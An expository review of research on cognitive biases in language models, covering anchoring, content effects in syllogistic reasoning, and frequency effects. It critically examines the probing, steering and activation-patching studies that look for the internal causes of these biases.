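If tuning creates a bias, different base models tuned on the same examples should end up with similar biases. If the bias comes from the base model, it should remain when the examples change. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They tuned each on the dataset its developers had used and on the other model's dataset. The datasets were Tulu-2, which consists of conversations, and Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They ran each combination with three random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training) and scored the resulting twelve models on 32 biases.

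In the anchoring test, a model plays a manager who decides what share of some equipment to allocate to a project. The anchored version first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the answers with and without this question, divided by the larger answer, so a rise from 50% to 60% scores 10/60, or about 0.17. This score is not comparable with the anchoring index.

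| Base model | Tuning data | Anchoring, three seeds | Content effect on valid arguments, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.14, −0.03, 0.02 | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.13, 0.09, 0.02 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.16, 0.10, 0.19 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.28, 0.29, −0.01 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 |

In all twelve cases, the base model determines the direction of the content effect, which is negative for OLMo (−0.21 on average) and positive for T5 (0.09). Averaged by dataset, the effect is −0.06 for both. Anchoring is also higher on average in T5 (0.17) than in OLMo (0.06) and the same for both datasets, but it depends more on the random seed. With T5 and Tulu-2, two seeds produced the strongest anchoring in the table and the third produced none.

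To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with the same pretrained base were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. Models tuned on the same data were 1.24 apart, and models tuned on different data were 1.28 apart. They conclude that pretraining is the main influence on the biases. Pretraining does seem to matter more than tuning data, but models with the same base were only slightly more alike than models with different bases, so much of the variation has some other source.

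The experiment may also underestimate the effect of tuning. To save money, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.50 on valid arguments, while the cheaper copies averaged 0.10. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size as well as training text, so the effect attributed to pretraining could come from any of these differences. Still, the biases of six fully tuned models that other groups had made from Llama 2 and Mistral also clustered by base model.

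The two studies are compatible if tuning brings out tendencies that a base model already has. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found evidence of this in a related failure, where a hint such as "I think the answer is B" draws a model away from a correct answer. Most of their base models followed such hints in plain text. Tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints made it follow hints in chat format too. But *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never follow such hints, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour exists before tuning.

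OLMo's negative scores fit poorly with the common assumption that models get their biases from human text. Huang and colleagues' *CogBias* starts from the premise that human biases pervade this text. OLMo learned from human text too, yet it accepted valid arguments less often when their conclusions were believable than when the words were made up. It may just answer "invalid" more often when an argument is about real things. That would also explain why the version of OLMo tuned by its developers scored −0.32 on valid arguments but 0.53 on invalid ones, where "invalid" is correct.

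### An error that comes from predicting text

Some systematic errors can be explained without a model of human thinking. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that because language models learn to predict the next word of internet text, they should do better when the task and the answer are common in such text, even if the task has only one correct answer.

One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. There are 25 possible shifts, and the same procedure decodes all of them. Three are much more common online than the rest: 1 (the obvious example for explaining the idea), 3 (used by Julius Caesar) and 13 (used by internet forums to hide spoilers). The models had to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each shift, and the prompt stated the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of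 the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% at every other shift, including 2.

Difficulty can't explain why a model that can decode ciphers with shifts of 1 and 3 fails at 2. How often each shift appears in web text explains most of the pattern but not all of it. In the text that McCoy and colleagues searched, 13 was by far the most common shift, yet GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3. An effect of frequency is also consistent with GPT-4's sorting results. It sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but 32% into reverse order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. For numbers, where web text mentions both orders about equally often, it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

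The answer's own probability mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but 13% of sentences made of scrambled, unlikely words. Bayes' theorem shows why one might expect this:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every answer except the correct one, so the correct answer's frequency makes no difference. For an imperfect decoder, several answers remain possible, and the second factor favours whichever is most common in text. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 incorrectly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as the fluent sentence "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

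McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks, though they suspect people show weaker versions of most of these effects. Their explanation would hold even if people showed none of them.

Training a model to reason reduced these errors in one case but did not remove them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems before answering. It did much better on rare tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens on the second-letter version, which is rarer. On sorting, the gap between common and rare versions reappeared when all the words began with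 the same letter. Much stronger reasoning models have followed o1, so these figures are probably out of date, but they show that an effect of training can still appear in the number of tokens a model uses when it no longer appears in its accuracy.

### Errors that come from saving effort

People's biases may have a quite different origin. Lieder and Griffiths explain many of them by limited time and computation. In their approach, resource-rational analysis, they work out what a person should do given those limits, and treat some biases as a result of using limited resources well.

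Anchoring is a good example. Suppose someone would answer 33.6% to the United Nations question without an anchor. Starting from an anchor, each step of adjustment closes 40% of the remaining distance to that figure, and the effort of a step is worth 5 points of accuracy to her. (The numbers are invented to reproduce the medians from the wheel experiment.)

| Anchor | Gain from step 1 | Gain from step 2 | Gain from step 3 | Where she stops |
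|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 12.6 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 25 |

In both cases she stops after two steps. Her answers are still biased, but a third step would not be worth the effort.

This account implies that people should anchor more when time is short. Röseler and colleagues did not find this with classic anchoring questions, which counts equally against this account and the older adjustment model. If the account is right for some cases, though, people and models might make the same error for unrelated reasons. A person would anchor because adjusting takes time and effort, while a model might anchor because answers in text tend to be close to numbers mentioned just before.

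Griffiths, by contrast, took an error that language models share with people as a reason to look for a better explanation of the human data. People's estimates of the probabilities of combined events, such as "A and B" or "A or B", deviate from probability theory in a regular way, and psychologists had suggested that people were adjusting their estimates in light of past experience. According to Harvard Magazine's *Studying ChatGPT Like a Psychologist*, researchers then found the same deviations in language models, which in Griffiths's view lack the relevant experience. His reasoning depends on expecting the same error to have the same origin in people and models, but models might have learned the deviations from what people write.

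### From origin to process

The origin of a bias is how a system came to have it, and the process is the steps that produce it now. Huang and colleagues mix the two when they sort biases into four families by "underlying mechanism" but define one family by its origin, as biases that arise from a model's training.

Knowing where an error comes from does not reveal the process that produced it. McCoy and colleagues can explain why GPT-4 decodes a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12, but not how it decodes either. It might have learned the procedure and apply it unreliably, or it might have memorised the coded forms of individual words. They think its encoding results suggest memorisation, since it encoded 21% of ordinary sentences correctly but only 11% of unlikely ones. The same question arises in arithmetic. GPT-4 was better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt mentioned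 that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The mention could have helped it find either a general procedure or a memorised pair of temperatures, and they could not rule out either. Griffiths goes further, saying that ChatGPT does not shift the letters, according to Harvard Magazine.

Different origins don't imply different processes either. A language model has no need to save time, but it computes each token in a fixed number of layers. If it had learned to adjust from an anchor step by step, it could run out of layers before adjusting far enough, and so stop early much as a person does to save effort.

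Learning from human text is the hardest case, because the human process is then part of the model's origin. The model might copy only the traces that the process left in the text, or it might reconstruct the process because that is a good way to predict the traces. Suppose the people who wrote the text adjust from an anchor until they reach a number they find plausible, and that for the United Nations question they find anything from 25 to 45 plausible. The text records only that they answered 25 after seeing a 10 and 45 after seeing a 65. An anchor of 40, which the text never mentions, separates three things a model could have learned:

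| What the model learned | Answer after an anchor of 40 |
|---|---|
| Repeat the answer given after the nearest known anchor | 45 |
| Move its own guess of 33.6 by 36% of the distance to the anchor | 36 |
| Adjust from the anchor until the number is plausible | 40 |

An answer of 40 would fit reconstruction, but it would not show that the model got the process from the text. Writers who averaged instead of adjusting could have written the same two answers. Training on identical text with the same seed produces an identical model, whichever process the writers used. That model cannot match both groups of writers, so if it matches one, the match comes from how the model learns.

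A better experiment would simulate both groups of writers, record only their final answers to many questions with many anchors, and train one model on each group's answers. The test would use a situation missing from both sets, such as a new fact that raises the plausible range to between 50 and 60. After an anchor of 10, a writer who adjusts would now answer 50, while one who averages, with a new best guess of 55, would answer about 39. If each model followed its own writers in many such situations, that would be good evidence that models can reconstruct a process from the answers it produces. If the models matched their writers only in situations like those in training, they would have learned only the pattern of answers. Itzhak and colleagues' swaps cannot show which of these happens, because they changed which examples a model learned from without controlling the process that had produced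 them. Even after a clear success, researchers would still need to find out whether the model represents a plausible range, and whether changing that representation changes where its estimates stop.

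## Probes and steering: looking for a bias among a model's internal directions

Researchers usually use probes to find out whether a model represents something like a plausible range, and they often use steering to test whether changing the representation changes the answers.

### Training a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations at some layer carry the anchor from the wheel experiment. They run the model on many prompts, half with a 10 and half with a 65, and save the activations at the end of each prompt. Each prompt gives them a long list of numbers, h, and a label, which is 0 for the low anchor and 1 for the high one. They then train a classifier to predict the label from the list. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

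P(high anchor) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant b but does not change the language model. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on prompts they kept out of training.

A probe can score well because of what it learned itself, even if the model's activations contain little of interest. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn in this way. Their probes read the part of speech of each word (one of 45 labels) from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary one of the same labels at random. If "dog" happens to get label 17, it has label 17 in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They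 called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes appear equally accurate on parts of speech. But the large neural network learned the random labels almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

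This kind of control works best for properties of single words. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that it is less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences. This matters here because a bias depends on a whole prompt. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations cannot contain the information needed for a random task. Its new probe scored 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite.

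A control task also tests only for memorisation. If all the prompts with a high anchor were also longer, a probe could be highly selective and still be detecting their length rather than the anchor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property, but that follows only if the two sets of prompts differ in nothing else.

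Researchers can design a control for a difference they know about. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by using position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. A probe that used only position would do equally well on real and shuffled labels. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

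### Present but unused

Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show whether the model uses the property that the probe reads. Belinkov explains that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so a probe's success shows that the property correlates with the model's activations, but this test doesn't involve the model's answers. In an experiment he describes, he and two colleagues trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, making it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the models' activations.

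In the wheel example, even a model that ignores anchors would probably keep the number in its activations, because somebody might ask about it next. Belinkov does cite one study in which models' predictions tended to follow the properties that probes could extract more easily. A successful probe may therefore be some evidence that the model uses the property, but researchers have to intervene to find out.

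### Steering with a difference of means

To steer a model, researchers need a direction to push its activations in. They could use the probe's weights, but they often take the average activations in one condition and subtract the average in the other:

v = average of h after a high anchor − average of h after a low anchor

Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers. Two prompts with a high anchor give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two with a low anchor give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so v is (3, 0). The second number varies from prompt to prompt but has nothing to do with the anchor, and it drops out. To steer away from the high anchor, researchers subtract a multiple of v while the model is running:

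h′ = h − αv

Researchers choose the strength α. With α = 1, the activations (3, 1) become (0, 1), and the later layers use these new values. If the model's estimates after the number 65 then fall towards its estimates after the number 10, the change in activations has affected the estimates.

A large enough push in almost any direction will change a model's answers somehow, so researchers need to compare the effect of pushing along v, the proposed bias direction, with the effect of equally large pushes in random directions. They also need to show that the model normally uses v, because changing the answers by pushing along v doesn't show how the model usually produces them.

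To compare two directions u and v, researchers usually calculate their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Activations consist of thousands of numbers, so two random directions in activation space almost always have a cosine near 0.

### What the probes in *CogBias* detected

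*CogBias*, from April 2026, applies both tools to four families of bias: judgment (including anchoring), information processing (such as preferring whichever text comes first), social (stereotypes) and response (such as picking the first option in a list). Huang and colleagues ran 214 to 3,000 pairs of prompts per family through Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, then trained a linear probe for each of the models' 80 layers.

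In Huang and colleagues' first design, the "biased" prompt contained something likely to trigger a bias, such as news that a rival's product had failed. The "neutral" prompt was the same text with an added instruction to think carefully and rely on objective facts. The probes distinguished the two with more than 99% accuracy, which made the researchers suspicious. Accuracy was almost perfect even in the earliest layers, before a model has processed much of a prompt's meaning, and at the best layer it was 100% for all 30 kinds of judgment bias. They concluded that the probes had detected the added instruction.

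They had also trained probes on shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to about 50%. This control rules out luck, but it could not reveal the problem, because the instruction was a real difference between the prompts.

In the second design, both prompts contain guidance paragraphs of equal length. For judgment biases, one version tells the model that earlier examples are often reliable and that "these heuristics typically provide efficient and reasonable answers". The other tells it that earlier examples are unreliable and that the heuristics "can sometimes lead to systematic errors". The new probes averaged 97.8% over the four families, ranging from 93.9% for social biases to 99.8% for judgment biases. Huang and colleagues take this as strong evidence that models encode "bias-related reasoning policies".

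The prompts still differ in wording, though, and in the same way across a whole family, so a probe only has to recognise which of two paragraphs the model has read. The labels also come from the prompt, so a prompt counts as biased even if the model then gives an unbiased answer. At best, the probes detect whether the advice was to trust or distrust a heuristic, not whether the model is about to make the error.

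Huang and colleagues' reasons for rejecting the first probes also count against the redesigned ones. They call perfect accuracy in early layers a reliable sign of a superficial difference, yet the redesigned probes are nearly perfect in most layers for three of the four families. For social biases in Llama, the probes perform best at layer 2. As evidence of improvement, they report that the directions found at distant layers became less alike, with cosines below 0.3. But the average cosine was already 0.18 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen under the first design, so these figures don't establish a change. For response biases in Llama, the probes could hardly distinguish the two conditions once the model was writing its answer (an AUC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance).

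A better design would use identical prompts and label each one by how the model responded. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to the content effect in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. According to a later study, they contrasted activations that led to correct verdicts with activations that led to verdicts biased by content. Steering with the resulting direction reduced the content effect and made reasoning more accurate.

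When Huang and colleagues applied a probe trained on one model to the other, its accuracy was at chance (49.7%). They conclude that the two models represent biases differently. This result comes from the first probes, so it concerns the instruction. It would also be unsurprising even if the two models represented everything in the same way, because separately trained models have no reason to store the same information in the same places. If Llama marked a property with the 12th number in its activations and Qwen with the 500th, a probe would fail to transfer even if both models used the property identically. A fair test would first fit a translation between the two models' activations, much like the function f in Anderson's proof.

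### Would any push have reduced the bias?

Huang and colleagues then steered both models by subtracting the difference-of-means directions obtained with the second design. They tried 31 strengths between 0 and 3 at three layers per model, on 100 prompts per family. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26–32%.

Helpfully, they also tested random directions, and the results change how we should interpret the reduction. For each family and model, they steered with 100 random directions at a strength of 1.5. The table gives the average change in the bias score, the fraction of answers that count as biased.

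| Family | Llama, learned | Llama, random | Qwen, learned | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | −0.121 | −0.111 | −0.120 | −0.123 |
| Information processing | −0.116 | −0.087 | −0.117 | −0.100 |
| Social | −0.118 | −0.100 | −0.119 | −0.114 |
| Response | −0.130 | −0.145 | −0.120 | −0.122 |

None of the eight differences between learned and random directions is statistically significant, and in three cases the random directions reduced bias more. Huang and colleagues report an overall advantage of 1.6% for the learned directions, which they call systematic and say is evidence that the directions capture "meaningful bias-relevant structure". Their other interpretation, that any sufficiently large disturbance lowers the bias score, fits their results much better.

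It also fits the results of their test of whether directions are specific to one family of biases. A direction learned from one family reduced bias in the others by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.14 in its own. If the judgment direction contained something particular to judgment biases, it should have done noticeably worse on stereotypes.

Steering can lower a bias score just by making a model worse at answering, because a model that can no longer follow a question won't follow a misleading cue either. In a preliminary experiment, strong steering brought the score to zero for every family in both models. But at a strength of 0.5, accuracy on ten questions such as "What is the capital of France?" had already fallen from 100% to 6.7%, and at 1 and above it was zero.

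In their abstract, Huang and colleagues report the 26–32% reduction together with negligible loss of ability in Llama, but they measured the two at different steering strengths. They tested Llama's abilities on 25 benchmarks at a strength of 0.1, where bias fell by only 5–9%. The larger reductions in Llama needed strengths between 1.6 and 3.0. Steering Qwen against judgment biases at a strength of 2.2 lowered its benchmark scores by an average of 19 percentage points.

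The probes were usually most accurate around layer 40, while steering worked best between layers 0 and 15. This mismatch doesn't rule out that the model uses the directions the probes found, because a direction could be easier to detect in layers after the ones where it affects behaviour. But a general disturbance would also have the most effect in early layers, because it would carry through every later layer.

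### Shared organisation and two systems

Huang and colleagues base their phrase "shared functional organization" on a comparison of Llama and Qwen. The directions learned in the two models are almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.01. Yet the models' bias scores fell together as the steering strength increased, with a correlation of 0.62.

The results for random directions seriously weaken the case for the stronger reading of the phrase, that states inside the two models play the same causal roles. If a push in almost any direction lowers the bias score, and a harder push lowers it further, any two models' scores will correlate because they fall together. To support a shared organisation, Huang and colleagues would have to show that the correlation is clearly higher for learned directions than for random ones. The cosine of 0.01 is not evidence either way, since one would expect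 it from two separately trained models.

They also draw a parallel with dual-process theory, in which System 1 is fast and automatic and System 2 is slow and deliberate. They group judgment and information-processing biases together because these resisted corrective instructions and seemed to need strong steering in early layers, and they liken them to System 1 errors. Social and response biases gave way to instructions and to gentler steering in middle layers, so they liken these to "System 2 artifacts". These were the best settings:

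| Family | Llama: layer | Llama: strength | Qwen: layer | Qwen: strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 15 | 2.6 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Information processing | 10 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Social | 15 | 1.7 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Response | 15 | 1.6 | 10 | 0.3 |

The best layer differs between bias families only in Qwen. In Llama, layer 15 was best for judgment, social and response biases. The steering strength needed differs between families in both models, but each family has its own rule for what counts as a biased answer, so a family may need stronger steering just because its rule is harder to satisfy.

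Even a clean split would be weak evidence for two systems. Dual-process theory distinguishes the systems by speed and effort, and the steering experiments measured neither. The parallel also seems reversed, because in the theory an error that deliberation can override is a System 1 error. Elsewhere, Huang and colleagues describe response biases as products of training that have no direct human counterpart.

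The paper's limitations section says that the mechanisms in language models "differ fundamentally from human cognitive heuristics", which contradicts the paper's parallel between models and people if that parallel is about process. The experiments don't support this statement either, because they didn't compare any human process with anything in the models.

*CogBias* therefore supports the response claim for several biases, though it pools its results for 30 kinds of judgment bias, which reveals little about anchoring in particular. Random directions did about as well as the ones Huang and colleagues had identified, so the paper does not support the internal-cause claim and provides no identified cause to compare with people's.

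### Validity and believability in ten models

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for directions behind a single bias, the content effect. They used 1,280 syllogisms, half with conclusions that are true in the real world and half with false ones. The syllogisms cover all 64 possible pairs of premise types and draw on ten sets of terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Ten models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families had to answer "valid" or "invalid". When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, its accuracy was as follows:

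| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.92% |
| Invalid argument | 67.50% | 98.04% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure how much accuracy improves when belief points to the right answer, and average this over valid and invalid arguments:

Valid: 1.0000 − 0.6092 = 0.3908

Invalid: 0.9804 − 0.6750 = 0.3054

Content effect: (0.3908 + 0.3054) / 2 ≈ 0.348

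A score of 0 means belief makes no difference, and 1 means it fully determines the verdict. The ten models scored between 0.063 and 0.418. Reasoning step by step before answering reduced Qwen2.5-32B's score to 0.096 and raised its overall accuracy from about 82% to 95%.

The same formula gives about 0.47 for the people in the 1983 experiments by Evans and colleagues, but belief shifted their verdicts nearly twice as much on invalid arguments as on valid ones. For Qwen2.5-32B, the shifts were 31 percentage points on invalid arguments and 39 on valid ones. When the models answered immediately, belief shifted verdicts more on valid arguments in nine of the ten models, and equally on both kinds in the tenth. The comparison is rough because the people and the models judged different arguments, but the people's most common error was to accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, while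 the models tended to reject valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

To find a direction for validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the model's activations just before it answered "valid" and subtracted the average just before it answered "invalid". They grouped the activations by the model's own answers, whether or not they were correct, which avoids the main problem with the labels in *CogBias*. They used the same method to find a direction for plausibility (their word for whether a statement is true in the real world), with activations from a separate task in which the models judged 1,056 statements "true" or "false".

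Adding or subtracting the validity direction in late layers reversed nearly all of a model's validity verdicts, and adding or subtracting the plausibility direction reversed nearly all of its verdicts on truth. Steering in early layers had almost no effect. In the layers where steering worked, the two directions were similar, with average cosines of 0.53 to 0.64 for the two models examined most closely (the paper's text gives the lower end as 0.48).

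Steering also worked across tasks. Adding the plausibility direction could turn an "invalid" into a "valid", and adding the validity direction could turn a "false" into a "true". In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where adding a direction from one task reversed more than three quarters of the verdicts in the other. Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that the models conflate validity with plausibility and that this may explain the content effect.

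### Concepts or answer words?

Directions that work only in late layers could have a simpler explanation. Just before it answers, a model's activations have to determine which word comes next. The direction for validity might therefore amount to "the next word is 'valid' rather than 'invalid'". A model computes each word's logit by multiplying its final activations by a list of weights for that word, u. A change made in a late layer has few layers left to pass through, so adding v has roughly this effect:

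change in logit("valid") − logit("invalid") ≈ v · (u_valid − u_invalid)

"Valid" and "true" have related meanings and occur in similar contexts, so steering a model towards "true" may also steer it towards "valid". Since the prompt allows only "valid" or "invalid", this could reverse the verdict without affecting how the model assesses the argument. It would also explain both the similar directions and the steering across tasks.

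Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared the validity direction with directions from two control tasks. In one, the models judged whether one term is broader or narrower than another ("hypernym" or "hyponym"), using the same ten sets of terms. In the other, they judged whether requests were "harmful" or "harmless". The cosines with the validity direction were 0.10 to 0.13 for one control and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other. The similarity between validity and plausibility therefore doesn't arise just because both tasks have two possible answers or share a vocabulary. The low cosine for "harmless" also suggests that the validity direction isn't a general preference for favourable verdicts.

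The controls do not rule out the answer-word explanation, because neither has answers close in meaning to "valid" and "invalid". Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried three wordings of the validity prompt, but all ask for the same two words. A direct test would have the model answer A or B, with A meaning "valid" in half the prompts and "invalid" in the other half. A direction for the concept of validity should still work in this test, but a direction for the word would not. Another test would compare v with u_valid − u_invalid to see how much of v is a push towards the word.

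Step-by-step reasoning substantially reduced the content effect across the models but made no significant difference to the similarity between the two directions (p = 0.625). If the similarity caused the content effect, one would expect both to fall. If it reflects the answer words, one would expect it to stay the same, because "valid" and "true" are equally close in meaning however the model arrives at its verdict. It is also possible that the written reasoning determines the verdict before the shared direction can influence it. Bertolazzi and colleagues do not resolve this.

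They found that similarity predicts the size of the bias, which counts against the explanation from answer words. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a cosine 0.1 higher went with a content effect about 0.056 higher, after allowing for prompting style. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.010 to 0.101. The two explanations may also overlap, because a model with very similar directions for "valid" and "true" may be more likely to take "Is this valid?" to mean "Is the conclusion true?".

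### Removing the content effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by steering. They averaged a model's activations over all the validity prompts, subtracted the average over all the plausibility prompts, and added 1.5 times the difference to its activations while it judged validity. At layer 43 of Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 and raised accuracy from 81.62% to 82.21%. They also report that steering raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 86.54% to 96.70%, but they give the same figure for its step-by-step reasoning, so the steering figure may be a mistake.

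A low content effect alone would prove little, because a model that always answered "invalid" would score 0. But that model would be right on only about 58% of these syllogisms, and Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy stayed at 82%. So even without a comparison with random directions, we can tell that the steering did something more specific than disturb the model. The researchers chose the layer by its results, so the reduction in the content effect may be somewhat overstated.

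Steering reduced Qwen2.5-32B's bias but hardly changed its accuracy on the logic problems, so the model must have made about as many errors as before, spread more evenly over believable and unbelievable conclusions. The direction might reduce bias by separating validity from plausibility, as Bertolazzi and colleagues intended. But validity prompts differ from plausibility prompts in many ways, including the instruction and the presence of premises, so the direction could also work like a firmer reminder of which question to answer.

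The study supports the response claim for the content effect in ten models. It goes some way towards the internal-cause claim, because it identifies directions that can reverse verdicts and one that removes most of the bias at no cost in accuracy. What it lacks is evidence that the plausibility direction produces the content effect when nobody is steering. To test that, researchers could remove whatever part of the activations lies along that direction:

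h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1

If removing this direction eliminated the content effect without reducing accuracy, and removing a random direction did not do the same, researchers would have much better evidence that this direction is a cause of the effect.

The claim that people and models share a process remains untested. Bertolazzi and colleagues explain the human content effect by two kinds of thinking and the models' effect by the angle between two internal directions. These explanations describe different levels, so they neither agree nor disagree. A first test could measure whether a believable conclusion pushes valid and invalid arguments towards "valid" by the same amount, as a lowered threshold for answering "valid" would in people.

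## Tracing how an anchor reaches the answer inside a model

Steering shifts a model's activations in a calculated direction, which may produce a state that no ordinary prompt would. Activation patching replaces activations, usually with ones from another run of the same model. This method suits anchoring well because two prompts can be identical except for one number.

### Three runs

Suppose researchers have the two wheel prompts, one with 10 and one with 65. They want to know whether the activations at the anchor's position in layer 12 carry the anchor's effect. They run the model three times:

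1. **Clean run.** They give the model the prompt with 65 and save its activations at every layer and position. It estimates 45.
2. **Corrupted run.** They give it the prompt with 10. It estimates 25.
3. **Restored run.** They give it the prompt with 10 again, but at layer 12 they overwrite the activations at the anchor's position with those saved from the clean run. The later layers carry on from there.

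If the third estimate is 41, the patch has restored (41 − 25) / (45 − 25) = 80% of the difference. Repeating this for other layers and positions maps where the anchor's effect can be found.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that restoring clean activations tests whether a part of the model is sufficient for the behaviour, while corrupting them tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ if two parts carry the same information, because restoring either may bring the behaviour back but corrupting only one may change nothing.

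### From patches to circuits

Patches can be much smaller than a whole layer. Each layer has several attention heads, which separately gather information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which then does further calculation. Later heads and blocks can use the output of earlier ones. Researchers can therefore represent the model as a network of these components and look for a circuit, a subset of the network that reproduces a given behaviour by itself.

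Patching every connection separately takes too long. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of connections in GPT-2 Small, a very small model by current standards, on the order of 10,000. With 400 pairs of prompts, that would mean about four million patched runs. Researchers usually estimate the effects instead:

effect of a patch ≈ (new activation − old activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the measured output changes as the activation changes, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all activations. Suppose an activation is 2 in one run and 5 in the other, and the output falls by 0.4 for each unit the activation rises. The estimated effect is (5 − 2) × (−0.4) = −1.2.

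This estimate can miss an important connection if the output changes at an uneven rate. Suppose the output stays level until the activation reaches 3, then falls by 0.9 per unit. Raising the activation from 2 to 5 changes the output by −1.8, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero too. Averaging the gradients at 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 gives −0.6, and multiplying by the change of 3 gives the correct −1.8. The integrated gradients method averages this way, usually at points between the two prompts' inputs.

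*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) used these estimates to find circuits with a method called edge attribution patching, which scores every connection and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Because the scores are estimates, researchers still have to test the resulting circuit by actually patching the model.

### Ten questions in one model

Huang and colleagues, who created SynAnchors, used activation patching to study anchoring in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They randomly chose six comparison questions and four questions with unrelated numbers, all from those on which the model had anchored.

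Their clean run used the ordinary prompt, including the anchor. For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the model's input at important words, such as the anchor, "higher", "lower" and the subject of the question. They then restored the clean activations at one position and layer at a time. To measure the effect, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

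effect = D(clean, corrupted) − D(clean, restored)

The effect is large if the restored activations bring the model's probabilities for the next token back close to those of the clean run.

On the comparison questions, restoring the attention activations at the anchor and at "higher" and "lower" had a clear effect, but it was not much larger than the effect of restoring those at the subject of the question. In the feed-forward blocks, the anchor words mattered less than the subject. The model's own first answer, "Higher" or "Lower", hardly mattered. The anchor words had an effect only in the layers before the middle. The unrelated numbers also had some effect, but it was again smaller than the subject's and rarely appeared in later layers.

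Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is "shallow" and happens mainly in early layers, where a model combines neighbouring tokens into meaningful units. They see a partial analogy with selective accessibility, the theory that an anchor brings to mind facts consistent with it.

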